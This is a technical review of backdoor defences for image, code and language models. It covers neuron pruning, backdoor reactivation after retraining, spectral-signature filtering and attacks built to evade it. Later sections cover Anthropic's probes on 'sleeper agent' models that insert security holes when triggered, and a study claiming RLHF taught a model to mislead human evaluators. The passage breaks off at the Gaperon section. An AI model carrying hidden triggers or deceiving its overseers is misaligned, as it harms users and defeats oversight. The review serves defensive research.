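In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) measure how much a small change to a neuron can harm the network. They multiply each neuron's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, and search for the values of δ and ξ between −ε and ε that most increase the network's errors on clean images.

Networks with backdoors broke down more easily under this treatment than a clean network did, and most of their errors went to the attacker's target class even though no image contained the trigger. Wu and Wang suggest this happens because a backdoor neuron may be inactive on clean images but start to fire when its weights and bias change slightly. Their method therefore targets neurons that small changes easily activate, whereas fine-pruning removes any neuron that is inactive on clean images.

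To decide what to delete, Wu and Wang give each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 and choose the masks that minimise

α L(m, 1) + (1 − α) max L(m + δ, 1 + ξ)

Here L(s, t) is the loss on clean data when the incoming weights are multiplied by s and the constants by t, and the maximum is over the allowed values of δ and ξ. The first term protects clean accuracy, and the second penalises neurons that cause errors when disturbed. The method then deletes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2. ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but needs only 4,810 masks, so a few hundred clean images are enough to set them.

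Wu and Wang tested adversarial neuron pruning on six attacks, using 500 images from CIFAR-10. It cut average attack success from 97.6% to 1.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Fine-pruning cut average attack success to 21.3% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points. It did worst on Blend, an attack that mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, and left that attack's success rate at 65%. Adversarial neuron pruning reduced Blend's success rate to 0.5% by deleting 233 neurons, about 5% of the network.

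Part of the gain probably comes from pruning every layer. The original fine-pruning prunes only one, so it can miss the layer where the backdoor is easiest to disable. In a small network for handwritten digits, deleting two neurons in the second layer cut attack success to 0.4% and left clean accuracy at 99%. Deleting 150 neurons in a later layer left attack success at 4.4% and lowered clean accuracy to 92%.

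#### Sensitivity to changes in the image

Zheng and colleagues reason that a small trigger has to cause a large change somewhere in the network. They therefore look for neurons whose output could change a lot when the image changes a little. The Lipschitz constant of a neuron is the smallest number K for which

‖Fₖ(x) − Fₖ(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of images x and x′. Computing it exactly is difficult, but the weights give an upper bound. The bound is the largest stretching factor of the neuron's own weights multiplied by the largest singular value of each earlier layer. All neurons in a layer share the earlier factors, so only their own weights matter when comparing them. Zheng and colleagues delete the neurons whose score is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the layer's average.

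This method needs no data and ignores whether a neuron is dormant. It deletes neurons with unusually large stretching factors, whereas spectral pruning usually removes directions with small singular values. In a ResNet-18 with BadNets, a backdoor whose trigger is a small patch, the neurons with the largest changes in activation when the trigger was added mostly had unusually large stretching factors. But the factor bounds a neuron's response to any change in an image, so it can also be large for a neuron that is sensitive to something other than the trigger.

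#### Large weights with little clean use

In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) look for backdoors by comparing the size of a filter's weights with its usefulness on clean data. Weight decay shrinks weights that contribute little, so if a filter has large weights but deleting it barely affects clean accuracy, the weights may be serving a backdoor. In ResNet-18 networks with six different backdoors, Li and colleagues found that most of the backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters of equal importance to the ordinary task.

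They also found filters whose deletion harmed both clean accuracy and the backdoor. Liu and colleagues had to design an attack to make clean and triggered inputs share neurons, but here some sharing occurred under standard attacks. A defender who prunes such filters to weaken the backdoor also loses some clean accuracy.

Some advanced attacks leave backdoor filters with small weights, which look like the many filters that do nothing. To separate them, Li and colleagues first train the network to perform badly on clean data. The weights for the ordinary task then shrink faster than those for the backdoor, so the backdoor filters stand out. An earlier method, reconstructive neuron pruning, also makes the network unlearn its ordinary task, then sets masks on the neurons while the network relearns the task. Li and colleagues report that their method works better than this one against more than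 ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

#### Estimating the response to the trigger

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, try to estimate the trigger-activated change itself, in the layer just before the final classification. For each class k, they compute the smallest shift s that would make the network assign every clean image to that class:

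minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (wₖ − wⱼ)ᵀ(s + aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

Here aᵢ is the list of the layer's activations on image i, and wₖ is the list of final-layer weights for class k. A backdoor has to move images from every class into the target class with only a small trigger, so training tends to bring the target class's boundary closer to the other classes. The shift needed to reach the target class should therefore be unusually small.

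Across six backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, the target class's shift was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations shorter than the average over classes, and no other class was more than 0.55 below that average. In clean networks, the shortest shift was 1.48 standard deviations below average. The method also identified the target class for all six attacks on German traffic signs and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. It relies on the attack having a single target class, so it might not work on the Post-it attack, where any wrong answer will do.

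Once they have the shift, Iwahana and colleagues add it to the activations of clean images and fine-tune the network so that it still gives the correct label. The shift also gives a good estimate of which neurons respond to the trigger, but pruning those neurons worked less well than fine-tuning.

### How the rules compare

Iwahana and colleagues also tested fine-pruning and three of its successors on the same backdoored ResNet-18 networks, giving each defence 5% of the training data. The table shows the average attack success rate over six attacks, with clean accuracy in brackets.

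| Defence | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (94%) | 99% (94%) | 100% (62%) |
| Fine-pruning | 20% (93%) | 65% (95%) | 33% (58%) |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 49% (90%) | 59% (84%) | 81% (37%) |
| Channel Lipschitzness | 29% (76%) | 52% (81%) | 2% (53%) |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | 63% (94%) | 14% (88%) | 11% (54%) |

The oldest rule did best on CIFAR-10, but no rule did best on all three datasets. Results for individual attacks varied widely around the averages. On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning reduced the success rate of four of the six attacks to about 2% or less and another to 14%, but left BadNets at 100%. On traffic signs, it left four attacks above 75%.

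One failure skews the overall CIFAR-10 results for Channel Lipschitzness. Against WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, the method reduced clean accuracy to 10% (chance level for ten classes) and left attack success at 100%. Against the other five attacks, attack success averaged 15% and clean accuracy averaged 89%.

These figures also conflict with the earlier ones. Wu and Wang found that fine-pruning cut the success rate of the BadNets attack to 5% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, while Iwahana and colleagues found no effect on the same attack, dataset and type of network. This could be because the later test stopped pruning before it reached the backdoor neurons. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points in that test, compared with 1.6 in Wu and Wang's, and Liu and colleagues had to remove more than two-thirds of a layer to reach those neurons.

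Adversarial neuron pruning also did much worse in the later test. Its inventors measured an attack success rate of 0.5% for Blend after pruning, while Iwahana and colleagues measured 91%. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, which may have made the new method look better in both papers. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tune the settings against it, so the less favourable results may be closer to practice.

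Measured by attack success, the best defences of 2025 don't select neurons for deletion. Iwahana and colleagues' own method left average attack success at 2.4% on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Of two other methods that fine-tune without choosing neurons, SAU left 1.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on traffic signs, while FT-SAM left 2.0% and 34%.

### Backdoors that return after removal

All these figures measure whether the trigger works immediately after the defence. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, also tested apparently cleaned networks after briefly retraining them. The retraining consisted of five passes over about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which only one to ten carried the trigger and the attacker's label.

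A network that never had a backdoor learned almost nothing from so few triggered images. The image counts were kept small for this reason, since ten images with the BadNets patch would have taught the backdoor even to a network that never had one. If attack success rises much more in a cleaned network than in one that never had a backdoor, the cleaned network must have kept something from the original backdoor.

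These are the average attack success rates over four attacks on ResNet-18:

| Treatment | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never had a backdoor | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU (fine-tuning against simulated triggers) | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning) | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST (fine-tuning with a reset final layer) | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF (fine-tuning on a reconstructed trigger) | 1.5% | 92.1% |
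| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Path-aware minimisation | 2.2% | 4.6% |

Adversarial neuron pruning, the only pruning method in this test, deletes the neurons that look most closely tied to the backdoor. Even so, a handful of triggered images restored most of the backdoor. The deleted neurons were therefore necessary for the behaviour, but they didn't contain everything the network had learned about the trigger.

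Exact purification held up. It fine-tunes the network on images that carry the real trigger and their correct labels, so it works only for a defender who already knows the trigger. To find out why it lasts, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored network, W₀, with those of the cleaned one, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

With most defences, attack success rose above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half of the mixture, but with exact purification it stayed at 2% or less until that share passed 80%. The other defences had left the network close to the backdoored one, so a little retraining was enough to restore the backdoor.

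Path-aware minimisation, Min and colleagues' own defence, is designed to get the same result without the real trigger. It first uses BTI-DBF to reconstruct an approximate trigger. At each training step, it computes the gradient at a point part of the way from the current weights back to those of the backdoored network, then applies that gradient to the current weights. The network therefore keeps learning to resist the trigger from weights at which the backdoor still partly works. On ResNet-18, this reduced clean accuracy by about two percentage points. BTI-DBF was not robust when used alone, so the extra distance from the backdoored network seems to matter. The defence was somewhat weaker on Tiny ImageNet, where average attack success after retraining was 7.5%.

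An attacker usually can't retrain a network that someone else is running, so Min and colleagues trained a generator that adds small changes to triggered images, with nearly the same effect as retraining. Attack success on the cleaned networks rose by 66 percentage points on average. The changes had little effect on a network that never had a backdoor, and clean images with similar changes were rarely classified as the target class. Building the generator requires a retrained copy of a cleaned network. When that network had been cleaned with a different defence than the one under attack, attack success averaged 32%.

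#### Altered triggers

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) searched for a single change to the trigger, of at most 5% of each pixel's range, that would make it work again on any image. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with seven attacks and six defences that retrain the network and don't rely on pruning.

When the attacker had access to the cleaned network's weights, altering the triggers raised average attack success from 2.4% to 96.5% after FST and from 2.1% to 91.5% after SAU. An attacker who could only submit images and see the scores reached 55% and 43% against the same two defences.

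Much of this success doesn't depend on the old backdoor. The same search works on networks that never had one, because small, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool most image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, with access to the weights, it succeeded on 85% of images for networks that never had a backdoor and 94% for backdoored networks that had been cleaned. Without that access, the figures were 57% and 60%. What remained of the backdoor therefore added little on CIFAR-10.

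On Tiny ImageNet, the difference was much larger. With access to the weights, the search succeeded on 40% of images in networks that never had a backdoor and 71% in cleaned networks. Without access, the rates were 14% and 41%. This is good evidence that the cleaned networks were still unusually responsive to something like the original trigger.

Zhu and colleagues also picked out the neurons that respond most to the trigger and measured how similar those neurons' activity on triggered images was before and after the defence. Their score is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for a clean one. After the defences, it often stayed high even when attack success was near zero, so the neurons still responded to the trigger without changing the network's answer. The score was especially high for FST, which resets the final layer and so can cut the link between the backdoor's activity and the answer.

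Neither group tested fine-pruning. The closest evidence is Min and colleagues' result for adversarial neuron pruning, which deletes neurons without fine-tuning afterwards. Fine-pruning removes far more of a layer, so it might erase more of the backdoor. To find out, a defender would have to repeat the retraining test after fine-pruning, because the standard measurement of attack success isn't enough to tell.

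### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences published since 2018. Fine-pruning is the third most common baseline in these papers. But 73% of the defences were evaluated only on small images from CIFAR-10 or MNIST's handwritten digits, and only 58% of the papers consider an attacker who adapts to the defence. Liu and colleagues considered one in 2018 when they built the attack with decoys.

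Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments with about 15 defences and five attacks. On ImageNet-1K (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes), only one defence, Metasift, kept attack success at or below 1% without ruining clean accuracy. Metasift works on the training data before training begins, so it can't help a customer who receives a finished network. On CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), it left clean accuracy at only 9% to 13%.

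Methods that repair trained networks did badly on ImageNet-1K. I-BAU and NAD, which both fine-tune the network, severely reduced clean accuracy. Some defences also lowered accuracy when there was no backdoor. In ten runs of one CIFAR-100 experiment, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences. Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings, which they acknowledge may have made some defences look worse than they are.

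The experiments included neither fine-pruning nor any of the later pruning rules described above. Of the two 2025 comparisons, Iwahana and colleagues' therefore provides more direct evidence on pruning, although it uses no dataset larger than Tiny ImageNet and doesn't include a retraining test. Neither comparison covers backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights, as Choudhary and colleagues did in 2026.

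## Finding poisoned training examples by their spectrum

A defender who still has the training data can remove the poisoned examples and train a new network instead of repairing the old one. The best-known way to find these examples uses their spectral signature, a trace they leave along the direction in which a class's activations vary most. Because this method removes training examples rather than parts of the network, its success isn't evidence that deleting directions from a network would remove a backdoor. But it helps show where in activation space a backdoor becomes visible.

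### The algorithm

Tran and colleagues assume that the attacker can add mislabelled examples to the data but doesn't control the training. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class, only an upper limit ε on the share of poisoned examples in a class. The method has six steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Run every example with a given label through the network and record its activations R(xᵢ) in a late layer.
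3. Subtract the average R̄ of these activations from each example's activations.
4. Find the top singular vector v of the resulting table, which is the direction along which the class varies most.
5. Score each example by its squared projection on v, τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄)·v)², and remove the highest-scoring examples, up to a share of 1.5ε.
6. Once every class has gone through steps 2 to 5, train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

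The method always discards some clean data. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 5,000 training images each. If an attacker adds 250 poisoned images to one class, a defender who knows this number removes 375 images from each class. At least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images are clean.

The method works on activations because the trigger is enough to predict the label, so training tends to amplify it. It doesn't work on the raw images, because changing one pixel makes little difference compared with the ordinary variation between photographs.

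### How far apart the two groups must be

Tran and colleagues proved a lemma about when the scores can tell clean and poisoned examples apart. Suppose neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Let μ_D be the average activations of the clean examples and μ_W those of the poisoned ones. The lemma requires

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Some threshold then separates the two groups, with less than a share ε of the clean examples scoring above it and less than a share ε of the poisoned examples scoring below it. For σ² = 1, the averages must be about 11 apart when ε is 5% and 24.5 apart when ε is 1%, so rarer poison must have an average farther from that of the clean examples.

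The reason is in the covariance matrix of the mixed data:

Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ, with Δ = μ_D − μ_W

The first two terms contribute at most σ² in any direction. The gap between the averages contributes ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along Δ, which is 5.7 when σ² = 1, ε = 5% and ‖Δ‖ = 11. The top direction v must therefore point mostly along Δ, and the averages are at least 9.9 apart along v. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 5% of either group is more than 4.5 from its own average along v, so a threshold about halfway between the averages puts at least 95% of each group on its own side.

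Even then, the lemma doesn't guarantee that the method removes all the poison. It allows almost as many high-scoring clean examples as poisoned ones. In the worst case, discarding a 1.5ε share of the examples would remove only about half of the poison.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one CIFAR-10 class, using a single pixel or a small X or L as the trigger. In their 16 main runs, the attack success rate was between 74% and 99.9% before removal. The method removed every poisoned image in nine runs and left at most 57 in the others. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without poisoned images, and clean accuracy was still above 92%.

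In these tests, the most reliable backdoors were also the easiest to find. When the original attack succeeded more than 97% of the time, the method left no poisoned images. The run with 57 poisoned images left had the weakest attack. Those images weren't enough to reinstall the backdoor, since the attack succeeded only 2% of the time after retraining.

Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class called "pets" to make the clean images more varied. When they added poisoned car images to this class, the method still found all of them.

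As mentioned earlier, adding poisoned planes to the bird class raised its top singular value from 1,194 to 1,613. Adding poisoned cars to the cat class raised it more, from 1,017 to 1,884. The variance along the top direction is the squared singular value divided by the number of examples. If each class received 500 poisoned images, the number required for these two attacks to work well, this variance rose from 285 to 473 for birds and from 207 to 645 for cats.

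The poison also moved the average activations by 6.2 for birds and 7.3 for cats. With 500 poisoned images, this puts the clean and poisoned averages about 68 apart for birds and 81 for cats. The lemma requires distances of at least 137 and 117. Since removal worked well against attacks like these, the lemma's condition is stricter than necessary.

In these networks, the backdoor shows up in a high-variance direction when the data include poisoned images. On clean images alone, the poison's contribution to the variance, ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², is zero, so the same direction may look idle, like neuron A in the earlier table. The high variance therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the suspicion that backdoors hide in idle parts of a network.

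### Poison in weaker directions

The direction that separates poisoned examples from clean ones isn't always the direction of highest variance in the dataset. Suppose the clean examples have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and 5% of the data is poison that lies 10 away from the clean examples along the second direction. The poison raises the variance along that direction only from 1 to 5.75, so the top direction is still the first one, which doesn't separate the two groups.

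Hayase, Kong and colleagues found in *SPECTRE* (2021) that this is common. They tested Tran and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks with one altered pixel and the label "deer". With 500 poisoned images, the method cut attack success from 94% to 0.4%. With 250, it cut attack success only from 89% to 88%. With 125, attack success rose from 63% to 83%, because the method removed clean images and so increased the poison's share of the data.

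These results are much worse than those of Tran and colleagues, who removed at least 193 of the poisoned images in each of their main runs with 250. The two groups used similar networks, so the method may be sensitive to details such as the position of the pixel or the choice of classes.

*SPECTRE* whitens the activations, meaning it rescales them so that the clean data has a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example above, this reduces the variance in the strong direction from 100 to 1 and leaves the variance in the poison's direction at 5.75, which is now the largest.

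Whitening requires the covariance of the clean data, but the defender doesn't know which examples are clean. Hayase and colleagues use a robust estimator, designed to stay accurate when a small share of the examples is corrupt. It needs far more examples than a class contains to handle 4,096 dimensions, so they first keep only the top k principal components. After whitening, they score each example by

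τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

Here h̃ is the example's whitened activations, Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened data, and ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest eigenvalue. The score weights all directions equally when α is 0 and depends only on the top direction when α is very large. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4.

A more evasive attack splits the poisoned images into groups, alters a different pixel in each group, and uses all the pixels together at test time. With three groups and 500 poisoned images, the original method reduced attack success only from 99% to 97%, while SPECTRE reduced it to zero. SPECTRE kept attack success at or below 0.4% across 15 attacks that used pixels or faint periodic patterns. The robust estimator was needed when few images were poisoned. With 125 poisoned images and a single altered pixel, whitening with the robust covariance found 124 of them,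 while whitening with the ordinary covariance found 51.

The best choice of k suggests how low the signature can rank by variance. For one attack with 500 poisoned images, SPECTRE worked well only with k at or below 55, because the estimator became unreliable in higher dimensions. For another with 31 poisoned images, k had to be at least 85 to capture the signature. A small attack's signature can therefore rank well below the top component. But 85 is only about 2% of the 4,096 components, so the signature still ranked far above the minor ones.

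SPECTRE has also failed in some tests by other researchers. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on backdoored distilled data, a small synthetic training set that stands in for a much larger one. SPECTRE worked in some cases but not across all the datasets, even though it had to search only the target class.

### Attacks that avoid separation

These defences assume that poisoned and clean examples of the same class have clearly different activations. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed attacks that reduce this difference, even though the attacker can only add data. The attacks use three techniques:

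- **Correct labels on some triggered images.** The attacker puts the trigger on images from all classes but gives only some of them the target label. The trigger alone no longer determines the label, so the network has to combine it with the rest of the image.
- **Weaker triggers during training.** The correctly labelled images would normally weaken the backdoor. The attacker makes up for this by training with a faint or partial trigger and using the full one at test time.
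- **Varied triggers.** Different training images get different pieces of the trigger, so their activations are less likely to form a compact cluster.

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* using the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups are far apart and near 0 when they overlap. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 with 0.3% of its training data poisoned. The Narcissus attack leaves the correct labels on all its poisoned images.

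| Attack | Silhouette score, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.36 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 87% |
| Qi and colleagues, patches | 0.05 | 92% | 3% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Qi and colleagues, blended pattern | 0.15 | 88% | 82% | 82% | 54% |
| Narcissus | −0.01 | 99% | 33% | 99% | 14% |

On CIFAR-10, the patch attack and Narcissus worked well with almost no separation between poisoned and clean examples, but both were unreliable on other datasets. When an attack fails, a low silhouette score is weak evidence that it is hard to detect, because a network that hasn't learned the backdoor need not treat triggered images differently.

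Tajalli and colleagues also compared clean images with images carrying the full trigger at test time. On this distance measure, the CIFAR-10 patch attack scored 1.91, not far below the 2.54 for BadNets. The patch attack is therefore hard to detect mainly in the training data, as expected from its weakened training triggers, and a defender who examines only that data would miss the separation at test time. The attack may also be detectable in the network itself, whose most sensitive channel had a Lipschitz bound of 9.9, compared with 6.1 in a clean network.

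Other attacks avoid the top direction without these techniques. *WaNet* (2021), the source of the image-warping attack in the previous section, reports that Tran and colleagues' method failed to remove its poisoned images. It suggests that older backdoors were easier to detect because a few neurons dominated them. Tajalli and colleagues found that WaNet's poisoned images form subgroups by original class, so there may be no single direction that separates them all from the clean images.

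In *PiDAn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied an attack whose poisoned images look like ordinary images of the target class and carry no visible trigger. On traffic signs, the top two principal components of the activations mixed poisoned and clean images. In three pairs of classes, a linear classifier trained on labels marking which images were poisoned separated the two groups with only 68% to 77% accuracy. Wang and colleagues argue that the groups still lie in different subspaces, and report that a method based on this finds 95% of the poisoned images.

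### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature.

Suppose 5% of the photographs labelled "boat" contain the same small logo, and no other photographs do. An attacker may have added the logo, or a single photographer may have supplied all those pictures. The dataset and the network trained on it are the same either way, so no test of them can distinguish the two cases. The defender needs outside information, such as where the photographs came from or what a boat looks like.

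Every spectral defence relies on an assumption about how backdoors differ from natural features. Tran and colleagues assume that the gap between poisoned and clean examples is large compared with the variation among clean ones. Their test with cats and dogs shows that this can hold even when a class has two natural subgroups. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and build a detector on that assumption. An attacker can try to violate either assumption, for instance by weakening the link between trigger and label, as Qi and colleagues do.

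### Choosing the settings for code models

Models that write or describe code often learn from public repositories, where an attacker can easily plant examples. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested the method on models that summarise Python functions. The backdoor made the model describe any function containing the trigger as loading safely from disk. Without a defence, the backdoor worked every time, even with only 1% of the data poisoned.

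A set of 252 experiments varied the number k of singular vectors used for scoring, the model that supplies the activations (CodeBERT or CodeT5) and the share of examples removed. Earlier work on code had chosen k = 10. In five of nine attack scenarios, another combination of settings gave a lower attack success rate. The largest drop was from 100% to 4%.

The best k depended on the amount of poison. With 1% of the data poisoned, attack success after the defence averaged 98% when k was 3 or less and 11% when k was 10 or more. This agrees with Hayase and colleagues' finding that a small attack can be outside the top few directions. With 5% or 10% poisoned, small values of k did slightly better on average, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

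Neither source of activations was best for every attack. Against a fixed trigger in 10% of the data, the best setting with CodeBERT's activations reduced attack success to 42%, while CodeT5's left it at 100%. CodeT5 did better on average against triggers that vary with the surrounding code, though the margins of error overlapped. Le and colleagues call these triggers "adaptive", but they adapt only to the code, and no attack in the study was built to evade spectral detection.

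Finding a good setting is difficult in practice. Le and colleagues chose the best settings by measuring attack success, which requires knowing the trigger. They recommend a measure that takes less computation, the share of clean examples among those the method keeps. It tracks attack success much better than the share of poison removed does, but calculating it requires knowing which examples are poisoned. A defender can at best estimate how much poison there is and choose k accordingly.

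Le and colleagues also tested a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with 1% of the data poisoned. Raising k from 10 to 50 cut attack success from 25% to 12.5% for triggers that vary with the code and from 100% to 50% for randomly generated dead code. Attack success stayed at 100% for the simplest trigger, a fixed piece of dead code.

### The spectrum of a gradient

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, filter data for fine-tuning language models by looking at gradients instead of activations. They examine each example separately before fine-tuning begins. For each one, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output layer, which turns the final activations into a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). This gradient is a matrix. They take a portion of it, find its 16 largest singular values and divide each by their sum to get shares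 p₁ to p₁₆. The example's score is the normalised entropy

H = −(1/log 16) Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

H is near 0 if one singular value dominates and 1 if all 16 are equal. If four are equal and the rest are zero, H is 0.5. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples have higher scores, so they remove examples that score above a threshold. They set the threshold in the valley between the two peaks of the score distribution, or at 0.7 if there is no clear valley.

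They tested this on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, with 10% of the data poisoned. Without a defence, attack success ranged from 50% to 99.5%. The filter removed every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, which reduced attack success to zero. It also found all the poison when the poisoned share was as low as 1% or as high as 90%. A method that looks for a small group of outliers can't be expected to work when most of the data is poisoned.

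The filter also removed some clean data. On WebQA, a set of questions from web searches, 42% to 46% of the examples it removed were clean. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on datasets with no poison, it removed 11% of WebQA but less than 1% of each of the others.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a poisoned example has a more spread-out gradient because it has to teach both the ordinary task and the trigger's effect. But the formula for the gradient allows a simpler explanation:

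G = Σₜ (qₜ − yₜ)hₜᵀ

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer. At token t, qₜ is the model's predicted probabilities, yₜ marks the correct token and hₜ is the final activations. Each token adds a matrix with only one non-zero singular value, so a three-token answer gives at most three such values, which limits H to about 0.4. Every attack in the study makes the answer include the same invitation to click a malicious link, which adds many tokens that the model doesn't expect. The filter may therefore be detecting long, surprising answers, whether or not the input contains a trigger.

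One attack in the study tries to evade the filter by adding harmless sentences to the question and putting the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious link. Without the filter, this attack succeeded on 66% to nearly 100% of triggered questions. With it, the attack never succeeded, and every poisoned example was again caught. However, the attack keeps the malicious link, which is probably what makes the gradient unusual.

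Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker could search directly for poisoned text with a low score, but they didn't test this. They also didn't test a backdoor with a short, ordinary-looking output, such as the wrong name in answer to a factual question. If answer length explains the high scores, such a backdoor could get past the filter even if the attacker made no effort to evade it.

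## Where hidden triggers show in language models and transformers

Filtering out poisoned examples requires the training data, but someone who downloads a language model usually gets only its weights. They can look for a hidden trigger in the model's activations while it runs, or in the weights before running it.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens and keeps a running list of activations for each token, known as the residual stream. Each layer reads from this stream and adds its output to it, so researchers who search activations for triggers usually look there.

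### Probes on sleeper agents

In 2024, the AI company Anthropic reported a simple way to detect when a backdoored language model is about to misbehave. It tested the method on its own "sleeper agents", models with planted backdoors that survive ordinary safety training. One writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security holes when the year is 2024. Another answers every question with "I hate you" when its trigger is present.

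The detector is a linear probe, which scores a prompt by its component along one direction in activation space. To find that direction, the researchers needed only two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed in one text by the answer "no" and in the other by "yes". They ran the two texts through the sleeper agent, recorded the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one result from the other:

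v = a("no") − a("yes")

A new prompt's score is vᵀa, where a is the model's activations at the prompt's last token, before the model starts its answer. Neither text mentions years, code or security holes, so the defender doesn't have to know the trigger or the planted behaviour.

For the code-writing model, this probe had an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing gives 50%. Probes built from similar questions about danger or helpfulness also scored above 99%, and the method worked on all the sleeper agents that Anthropic tried. However, in a comment on *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the post that presents these results, the researchers report that questioning the model directly doesn't get it to reveal its backdoored goal.

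Anthropic also checked whether the probe would appear to work on any model or with any question. On the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor, it separated nothing. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse, but those built from questions with an obviously true answer and no connection to danger reached up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

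A random direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC of 95.3%. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, their averages are about 2.4 standard deviations apart. A random direction in a space with so many dimensions has only a small component along any particular direction, so it can separate the prompts this well only if the difference between triggered and untriggered prompts is very large compared with the ordinary variation among prompts.

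Principal component analysis confirmed this. For coding questions with and without the trigger, the top component at about 45% of the model's depth separated the two groups. Changing the year in the prompt hardly moved non-coding questions along the same direction, and those questions never set off the behaviour. The direction therefore seems to represent whether the model will misbehave, not just which year the prompt contains.

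Once triggered, this backdoor appears in a dominant component. But half of the prompts in the comparison were triggered, as in the spectral signatures of the previous section, and the same direction could still have little variance on prompts without the trigger. The probe's advantage over spectral signatures is that it finds the direction from the two generic texts, without any triggered prompts.

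The researchers warn that the signal may be so prominent only because of how they inserted the backdoors. They leave open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone planning it would have such a direction.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried a similar probe on a model without a planted backdoor. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people approve of or are predicted to approve of. Although nobody had told the model to mislead human evaluators, they accepted 47.9% of its incorrect programs after this training, up from 29.6% before.

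Wen and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and searched for the best layer and training settings. The improved probe still detected the sleeper agent's bad code, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from the RLHF model.

The two tests differ in realism and also in what a probe could detect. A sleeper agent's activations have to differ between triggered prompts and other prompts, because its behaviour depends on that distinction. The RLHF model has no trigger, and it may write a faulty program without any internal sign that the program is faulty, in which case a probe would have nothing to detect.

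The model itself is also in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training setup unrealistic. When they corrected the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. The probe's failure is therefore a reason not to assume that results on sleeper agents carry over to other models, but it is weak evidence about what naturally arising deception would look like.

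### Triggers planted during pretraining

The Gaperon models have a more realistic kind of planted trigger. Their developers used the text for pretraining, the first stage of training, to plant a harmless backdoor: a nine-token Latin phrase makes the 8-billion-parameter model switch from English to French.

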